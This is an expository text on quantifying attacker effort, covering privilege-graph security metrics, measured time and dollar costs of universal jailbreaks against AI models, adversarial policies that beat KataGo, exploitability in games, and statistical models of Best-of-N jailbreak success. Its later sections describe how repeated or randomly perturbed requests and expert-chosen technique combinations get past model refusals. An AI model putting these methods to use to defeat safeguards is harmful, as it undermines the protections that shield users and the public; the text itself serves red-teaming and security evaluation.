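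Suppose a dishonest support clerk at the payment service wants the power to approve payments. The clerk can get it directly, with a mean effort of 1,000 units, or through a supervisor's account, with a mean effort of 100 units for each of two steps. If the effort for each arrow follows an exponential distribution, the rates add. The clerk's first success comes at a rate of 1/1,000 + 1/100 = 0.011 per unit of effort, so it takes 91 units on average. Ten times in eleven, this first success is only the supervisor's account, and the remaining step takes another 100. The mean effort is

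91 + (10/11) × 100 ≈ 182.

This calculation assumes a "memoryless" attacker, who considers only the vulnerabilities that the newest privileges open up. An attacker with "total memory" also keeps trying the direct route after reaching the supervisor's account, which lowers the mean to 174.

Now suppose the service introduces another weakness that lets the clerk reach an archive account with 10 units of effort. Getting from there to the target takes 10,000 more.

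| Measure | Before | After the new weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METF, total memory | 174 | 171 |
| METF, memoryless | 182 | 9,027 |
| Effort along the shortest path | 200 | 200 |
| Number of paths | 2 | 3 |

The memoryless figure rises fiftyfold because the attacker usually moves into the archive and never considers going back. By this measure, the new vulnerability makes the service much safer, which is absurd if the attacker is sensible. The total-memory figure changes as it should, but it is sometimes too complex to calculate. Both versions of METF can be lower than the effort along the shortest path because the attacker can work on several vulnerabilities at once without extra effort, like the attacker in Brandão and Bessani's model, who works on all the machines at once.

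Deswarte and Kaâniche tested the measures for 13 months, from June 1995, on a Unix network with about 700 users and 300 machines. A program searched the network for 13 types of vulnerability and assigned each type one of four weights, from 10 for "immediate" to 10,000 for "very difficult". The length of the shortest path was not sensitive enough to reveal important changes in security, and the number of paths changed so often that it would have caused many false alarms. The memoryless version of METF responded well to important events. They acknowledged that the weights were arbitrary and that nobody knew whether real attackers behaved like either model.

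McQueen and colleagues objected that privilege graphs become too large to manage for real systems, and that the probability model used with them may not suit an intelligent adversary. The 13-month trial partly answers the first objection. The second is more serious, because in the calculation the attacker picks vulnerabilities partly by chance, whereas a well-informed attacker would plan the whole route.

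### Verendel's verdict

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Verendel surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to express security in numbers and found that the validity of most methods was still unclear. Few researchers had tested their methods against data from systems in operation or compared them with one another, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields, such as reliability engineering, without good evidence that those assumptions held for attacks. Verendel also warned of the risks of relying on such numbers. Deswarte and Kaâniche had been similarly cautious. They wanted to study real attackers by setting up decoy computers, but did not expect this to yield plausible attack rates or distributions of effort.

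A measure of attacker effort can be useful for comparisons even if its absolute value means little. If the same testers attack two versions of a system under the same rules, and the second takes them ten times as long, the operator has evidence that the second is harder to breach, even without knowing how many hours a criminal would need. Deswarte and Kaâniche intended METF for this kind of comparison, to track one network as its users and configuration changed.

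Comparisons can also be wrong when they rest on guessed weights. In the clerk's original graph, the operator can close either the direct route, leaving a mean effort of 200, or the route through the supervisor, leaving 1,000, so closing the supervisor's route looks five times better. But if the direct route really takes 100 units instead of 1,000, an error of one step on the trial's scale, closing the supervisor's route leaves only 100, and closing the direct route is better. The reply to Verendel is therefore much stronger when testers have measured the effort than when an analyst has assigned it. It also doesn't help an owner who wants to know the probability of a breach next year.

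### Hours and dollars to defeat AI safeguards

Tests of AI models now measure attacker effort. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and add programs that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer anyway, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Since all of these systems could be broken, the strength of their safeguards could be compared only by how much effort a jailbreak required.

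AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. Each figure is a single measurement, which can vary a lot by luck. If both systems were equally hard to break and the times followed an exponential distribution, one test would still take at least 40 times as long as the other about one time in 20. The testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for the later one, which makes a real difference more likely.

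The 10-minute figure also leaves out the work of discovering that vulnerability, which is the offline effort that Littlewood and colleagues wanted to include. Later attackers can use the discovery without repeating that work, so publishing an attack can suddenly reduce the effort to breach from hours to minutes.

Effort also depends on what the attacker wants. Xander Davies of AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open models, whose parameters are public, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The owner of an open model cannot patch copies that others have already downloaded.

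Measurements of attacker effort can quickly go out of date. In 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tried, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the fix. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the effort needed against the new ones could be much greater or about the same.

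In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured attacker effort in money instead. In the week of 13 July 2026, they tested four models by combining known techniques at random. Finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 on average for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those two. Costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Other ways of estimating the costs changed the dollar figures but not the ranking, which supports the reply to Verendel.

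These prices apply to an attacker who combines techniques at random. When experts chose the combinations, the share that worked as universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert would therefore need far fewer trials, but the expert's time also costs money.

The lower bounds depend even more on the kind of attacker. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks reported before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. This is compatible with FAR.AI finding none in July, because the two organisations tested the safeguards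 at different times and AISI's testers were not limited to FAR.AI's list of techniques.

### When AI tools do the attacker's work

AI models also reduce the effort needed to attack other software. AISI measures their ability by the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a human expert would need. This length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. At exactly eight months per doubling, models would have reached 20-hour tasks around 2028.

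Models managed some of them much sooner. In one AISI test, the model must get through a simulated company network to a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three. These rates are below the 50% standard behind the trend, but an attacker who can make several attempts doesn't need a model that succeeds half the time. Guavy, a news service, reports that GPT-5.5 also took just over 10 minutes to solve a software-analysis problem that took human experts about 12 hours.

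Such abilities soon become cheap and widely available. In May 2026, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* noted that GPT-5.5 was publicly available, and pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user. AISI found that recent models with public parameters trailed leading closed models in cybersecurity performance by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

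By December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). The network imitates the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Progress of this kind reduces the effort to breach unevenly. Once a model can do a task reliably, the cost of that task falls from an expert's wages to the price of computing, while tasks beyond the model cost as much as before. The payment service's 400 hours might be worth £40,000 of a skilled attacker's time in 2024. If an AI agent can later do all but 20 of those hours for £500, the attack costs £2,500. A fraud that brings in £10,000 would then make a profit of £7,500 instead of a loss of £30,000,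 although the service's software has not changed. The operator can use the same agent to look for the flaw first, but a report that still gives the effort to breach as 400 hours, without stating the date or the attacker's tools, would give the operator no reason to start.

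## Exploitability in games and the failures of superhuman Go programs

Effort to breach is hard to measure partly because nobody can list everything a criminal might try. Board and card games avoid this problem because their rules define every legal move and determine who wins. Researchers can therefore train a program to search for another program's weaknesses and count how often it succeeds.

### What a rating averages over

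A player's win rate depends on the opponents as much as on the player, since anyone can raise theirs by playing beginners. Rating systems try to correct for this. In the Elo system, best known from chess, the expected score of player A against player B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

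The Elo formula assumes that strength is transitive. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, then A should score 91% against C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, and they all meet equally often, Elo gives them the same rating and predicts even games, although the winner of every game is certain.

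Playing more games against the same opponents does not show how a program would fare against new ones. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) compares game-playing programs using Glicko-2, a rating system that also tracks the uncertainty in each rating. This uncertainty shrinks as results come in, but low uncertainty means only that the rating precisely summarizes results against the opponents met so far. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) warn that programs developed against fixed opponents may just learn those opponents' particular flaws. They rank programs with methods that allow for cycles like rock-paper-scissors among the programs in a tournament, but these methods cannot account for opponents outside the tournament.

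### Measuring the best possible opponent

Exploitability replaces the average opponent with the most damaging one. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let σ be the strategy under test, τ any strategy the opponent could use, and u(τ, σ) the opponent's average payoff. Let v be the opponent's payoff when both sides play optimally. As *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it,

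exploitability of σ = max over τ of u(τ, σ) − v.

It is never negative, because the opponent can always get at least v by playing optimally.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the opponent is making a best response, the maximum equals v, and exploitability is zero. Conversely, any two strategies with zero exploitability form a Nash equilibrium. A player with such a strategy can announce it in advance without losing anything on average, like the guard who spends three quarters of the time at the more valuable site.

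In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. With a stake of 1 per round, the simplest opponents get the following results.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
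| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

An opponent who chooses at random gets the average of the last column, which is zero, so the player breaks even. Every other strategy is also a mixture of these three, so no opponent can do better than always playing paper. Since v = 0 in this game, the player's exploitability is 0.1 per round. In a club where scissors was more popular than paper, the same player would on average win more rounds than they lost, and a rating based on those games would be above average.

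### Finding a best response

In a small game, a program can find the exact best response by holding the tested strategy fixed and working backwards from the end of the game. In poker the responder cannot see the other player's cards, so at each decision the program weights each possible hand by how likely the fixed strategy is to have reached that point with it. It then picks the action with the highest average payoff. *Local Updates, Global Learning* computes best responses this way at every stage of training for four small games, including the Kuhn and Leduc poker that Kujur used.

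Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers instead freeze a copy of the program and train a new opponent against it. *NashPG* (2025), for example, uses exact calculation in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but in larger games trains a new opponent for 10,000 updates against each frozen version.

The trained opponent may be weaker than the best possible one, so its gain is only a lower bound on exploitability. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) tightens the bound by training three opponents with different methods and reporting the largest gain. The true exploitability could still be much higher.

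### A weak player that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They score points for territory and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. David Wu published KataGo, a free Go program, in 2019. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and how likely each side is to win. KataGo then searches possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Researchers measure this search in visits per move, and each visit follows one continuation to a new position. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

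Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. Their adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. It started with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed throughout the attack. When it read ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions, and then versions that searched more.

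The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, territory did not count if it contained enemy stones. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

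Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early, and it beat this adversary in all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the attack against the modified KataGo, the new adversary exploited a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. A human player could usually stop the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

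With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary, using 600 visits, beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. The win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits and to 72% when it used ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 82% and 72% figures each come from 50 games, so the 72% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

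The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. One of the researchers, a strong amateur who would lose to KataGo in a normal game, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People had played and studied with KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

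If the players take each colour equally often and draws are impossible, two optimal players would each win half of the games. The adversary's 97.3% win rate therefore means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. This figure has limited value because a perfect player would probably win almost every game against any program that makes mistakes, so the exploitability of all current Go programs may be close to 50 points. It is more useful to know that the adversary was trained with about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and that amateurs could beat it.

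### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In one test, it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended versions, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

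Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more than a year of training, along with two other defences. They report that a fine-tuned attack raised the win rate against the defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence. Win rates were lower at high levels of search. At 4,096 visits, they were 65% against a version from December 2023 and 75% against one from May 2024.

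They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position makes the recapture illegal, and the adversary uses the free move to rescue a group that had seemed lost. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so KataGo can correct it with more search.

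The next defence trained KataGo and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. KataGo learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but the adversary from the last round still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

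Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that was not used in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. With less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim, it learned another form of the attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. They call this the "atari" attack, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. The nine rounds of training had also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version beat the hardened one in 66% of games.

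Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and may fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. A fine-tuned ring attack still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution cannot be the only cause.

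The table shows the adversary's win rate by the number of visits the victim used per move. Each attack's training computation includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from, and is given as a share of the computation used to train the victim.

| Defence | Attack | Cost | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring | 10% | – | 97% | – |
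| Known positions (December 2023) | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Known positions (December 2023) | Fine-tuned ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Known positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

(The original attack costs 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

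The evidence against the vision transformer is weaker than the rest because the adversary had almost five times as much training as its victim. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolution with a transformer cut the success of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, judged on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. This is a large improvement against known attacks, but it does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo had also reduced the original adversary to zero wins before a fine-tuned version of that adversary beat it again.

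### Three kinds of robustness

Since a perfect player could probably exploit any of these programs, Tseng and colleagues needed a more practical standard than zero exploitability. They propose three definitions of robustness, based on what kind of mistake a program makes, how much effort it takes to find an attack, and how much extra search helps.

Human robustness means that a program does not lose through mistakes that people would avoid. In the test, a hypothetical observer who knows exactly where the program will go wrong can hand those decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The person therefore doesn't have to predict the program's weaknesses or play better than it throughout the game. All the defended Go programs failed, because an amateur could almost always see that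 KataGo should capture the stones inside the ring or keep the two stones it was about to give away.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a stated share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. It is a form of effort to breach, measured in computing time. Researchers can find only an upper limit for it, because somebody may discover an attack that needs less computation. The computation used to train the program is one upper limit known without any experiment, because an attacker could repeat that training and produce an equal, which would win half of the games. An attack is therefore informative when it takes much less computation than the program's own training, as the atari attack did at 5%. The attack on the vision transformer took 467%, so it does little to establish the least computation needed to beat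 that program, although it did win with 600 visits per move against 65,536.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as it gets more computation for each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this rate with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Their overall figure is the slowest improvement against any permitted adversary. Eight times as much search cut the atari attack's win rate from 81% to 4%, but sixteen times as much cut the win rate of the adversary from the last of the nine rounds only from 59% to 42%. Someone who had tested only the atari attack would have wrongly concluded that a modest increase in search made the program safe.

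### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's developers have continued to add examples of rings to its training. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Networks learn rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups and fail for rings, which are rare in self-play. Rings also differ in size, in the stones inside them and in the fights around them, so there are too many combinations to cover with examples, although people usually understand the idea after seeing a few.

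KataGo has since gained stronger networks based on transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often with the same amount of search. The 2022 version also judged ordinary fights extremely well but was vulnerable to the ring attack, so this improvement is not evidence that the new networks resist it. Only training new adversaries against them could show whether they do.

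A match in July 2026 gives an idea of KataGo's strength in normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the top South Korean professional, started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds for each move after that, according to the newspaper report 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly but won the second with an opening that settled much of the board early and protected his initial lead. He also won the deciding game, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls his series win the first by a human against an advanced AI engine. One of the world's best players needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo by good play, whereas the researcher who used the ring attack could beat an earlier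 version even after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

### Evenly matched card players

Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions, provides another comparison between ordinary results and exploitability. Each player builds a 30-card deck and plays it without seeing the opponent's hand. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network, without search. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, built a rival that plans whole turns. It generates several possible sets of hidden cards, evaluates each plan against them and picks the plan with the best average result.

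This kind of search treats each guess as if all cards were visible, which is theoretically unsound in a game with hidden cards. An agent that uses it might beat ordinary opponents but be easy to exploit. Rubin tested this by training an attacker for 250 rounds against a frozen copy of each agent.

| Agent | Win rate against ByteRL | Trained attacker's win rate | Attacker's peak win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
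| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 guesses | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Two agents that were almost equal against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an attacker trained to beat them. The result for ByteRL is well supported, since an earlier team had reached 90.4% with the same method. That earlier result also shows that the method can find weaknesses in this game, which makes the attacker's more limited success against the other agents more informative.

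The size of the difference is much less certain. Rubin made only one training run per agent, so luck could explain part of the difference, as well as the odd result that the version with more guesses lost more often. The two columns of win rates also come from different settings. The agent in the second row made 64 guesses and assumed nothing about the opponent's deck when it scored 50.5% against ByteRL, but it made 16 guesses and knew the deck when it faced the attacker. In another test, knowing the deck raised the search agent's score against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the agent that resisted the attacker may also have been somewhat stronger than ByteRL in ordinary play. The trained attacker might do better with more training or another method, and Rubin did not measure the exploitability of the version that beat ByteRL under official competition rules.

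### Gains from weak opponents

Like the guard's three-quarters rule, equilibrium play is safe but can miss gains against a weak opponent. Against the player who favours rock, it only breaks even, while always playing paper wins 0.1 per round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* discusses a compromise called a restricted Nash response, which is based on the assumption that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays freely. In this example, the best strategy depends on p as follows.

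| Probability that the opponent stays predictable | Best strategy | Gain if predictable | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 83% | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 83% to 95% | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Above 95% | Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The intermediate strategy gains 0.067 per round if the prediction is right and risks losing 0.33 if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. The player should take that risk only if the prediction has at least a five in six chance of being right. The player should play constant paper only if more than 95% sure, because it adds just 0.033 to the intermediate strategy's gain but 0.67 to its possible loss.

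The objection is strong in a poker tournament full of beginners, where a cautious expert could finish behind a bolder one. It matters less to an operator who mainly wants to avoid being robbed. Even then, zero exploitability is worth pursuing only if opponents can find and use the weaknesses it removes. Go programs remained useful training partners while anyone who knew the ring attack could beat them.

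### When an attack fails

As with image classifiers, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was too weak. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, which made those versions look robust. The adversary from the ninth round beat all of those versions, even at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

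Small choices in training an attack can decide whether it succeeds. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of 432 versions of one attack, each with different training settings, against six defences for learning agents. The strongest 5% of versions (about 22) against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. An evaluator who tuned the attack on an old defence and reused those settings on a new one could therefore mistake poor tuning for a stronger defence.

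Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness, especially if the same method has worked on similar systems and the evaluator has tuned it for the new one. They support a claim about the effort an attack requires, such as "this method did not succeed with 1,000 days of computing time", but they don't set an upper limit on exploitability.

### More players and shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with zero exploitability guarantees its user the value of the game. This guarantee does not extend to games with three players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays £1 to each of them. If all three choose heads, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a player who sticks to heads loses £2 a round if the others both switch to tails. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to £1 a round, but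 no strategy can prevent an average loss if the other two coordinate.

Researchers can still add up how much each player would gain by changing strategy alone. The total is zero exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, so here it is zero when everyone chooses heads, despite the danger from two players who cooperate. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a test with this limitation for Solly, an AI that plays three-player Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. An opponent trained to exploit Solly won about 1 unit per round against a version with little training and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had become harder for one opponent to exploit, but two opponents working together might have won much more.

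Exploitability also becomes ambiguous when players share interests. Two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so each habit belongs to an equilibrium. A driver who keeps left is safe in Britain but causes accidents in France, even though drivers in both countries want to avoid collisions. The most damaging opponent for this driver would crash on purpose, while an opponent who wants to avoid a crash would keep left too. In a zero-sum game these would be the same opponent, because hurting the other player is the only way to gain. When a system has to cooperate, the evaluator must decide which partners the system will meet and whether any of them would accept a loss to harm it.

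## Attack success over repeated attempts on language models

The attacks on Go programs took a lot of computing to find, but an attacker can sometimes beat a language model just by repeating a request. The model generates its answer one word fragment at a time and picks each fragment partly at random, so it may refuse a request on the first try and grant it on the fifth. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even a temperature of zero does not always make the answers identical. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) gave two commercial models the same 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

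An attacker with no special skill can write a short script that repeats a request thousands of times, perhaps with random spelling changes, and keep the one answer that gets through.

### One attempt and N attempts

Suppose the payment service adds a support chatbot that must refuse certain requests, such as one for another customer's card number. A tester tries 100 of these requests once each, and the chatbot complies with nine. Its attack success rate after one attempt, ASR@1, is 9%. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

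If attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 9%, that chance is 61% after ten attempts and over 99.9% after 100. The same formula gives the chance that N random reliability tests reveal at least one failure.

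But requests are not equally hard. Attacks might succeed 90% of the time on 10 of the 100 requests and never on the other 90. ASR@1 would still be 9%, but ASR@100 would be only 10%. For a given ASR@1, the formula with equal p always gives the highest ASR@N, because any variation between requests makes some harder than average.

### When some requests are harder than others

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success per attempt, θ. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is ASR@1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N, which works out as

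[Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. As N grows, the second fraction approaches N^(−α), and so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

For α = 0.4 and β = 4, the constant in square brackets is 1.69.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, equal p of 9.1% | ASR@N, Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
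| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% |

(The first two Beta figures come from the exact expression, because the approximation is poor for small N.)

The requests that are hardest to break govern the later part of this curve. After N attempts, most of the unbroken requests are ones with θ below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with θ below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the share below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). The easy requests fall in the first few attempts and have no further effect. With α = 0.4, every tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% as many requests unbroken. A request that has survived 100 attempts has an average chance of only 0.4% of falling to the next one, compared with 9% at the start. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies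 the opposite.)

The curve's slow rise in its later part also means that limiting attempts can reduce attack success less than an operator might hope. If the operator closes an account after ten suspicious requests, a criminal with 200 accounts gets 2,000 attempts, and ASR@2000 is 92%. Closing accounts after one suspicious request would cut the attempts to 200, but ASR@200 is still 80%.

The chance of success depends on what the attacker wants. The Beta figures describe an attacker who repeats each request on a list. An attacker who would accept any forbidden answer can instead pick a request at random for each attempt. The formula with equal p is then correct, with p set to ASR@1, and this attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success within 50 attempts.

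### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the law, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They tested all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges (programs that decide whether an answer is harmful). One attack randomly changed letters and capitals, another used a trained model to generate text that was added to each request, and the third used a reasoning model to rewrite the request. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then randomly drew 100 of those attempts per request, estimated α and predicted ASR@1000.

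The predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. The baseline also allows success rates to differ between requests, but it treats each request's observed rate as its true rate, so it assumes that a request can never succeed if all 100 attempts failed. By the 3/n rule, 100 failures rule out only a success chance above about 3% per attempt. At 1% per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The baseline's predictions were therefore too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and never too high.

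The Beta assumption passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest error, 6 points, was in one of the other three, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The method's own predictions were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and underestimates are more dangerous for a defender than overestimates. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models, and both target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are now old.

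Some requests may never succeed under a given attack, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. If these make up a share π of the list, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. When 100 attempts at a request have all failed, a tester cannot tell whether the request is unbreakable or very hard, so a prediction for a million attempts is much less reliable than one for 1,000.

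The same formula can be turned round to ask how many attempts an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues define Budget@τ as the predicted number of attempts per request at which ASR@N reaches τ:

Budget@τ ≈ {Γ(α+β) / [(1 − τ)Γ(β)]}^(1/α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, an attacker needs about 1,200 attempts per request to succeed on 90% of requests, 6,600 for 95% and 370,000 for 99%. This number is a form of effort to breach, counted in attempts. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed to reach 95%. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

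These predictions are good, but all three targets were close to the 200 attempts already made. The exponent 1/α makes longer extrapolations sensitive to small errors in α. In the example with α = 0.4, a tester who measured ASR@200 exactly but misjudged α by up to 0.05 could estimate Budget@95% at anywhere from about 4,500 to 10,900.

Testers with a fixed total number of attempts usually get more precise estimates by covering more requests than by repeating each one more often. In a simulation with these values of α and β and 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

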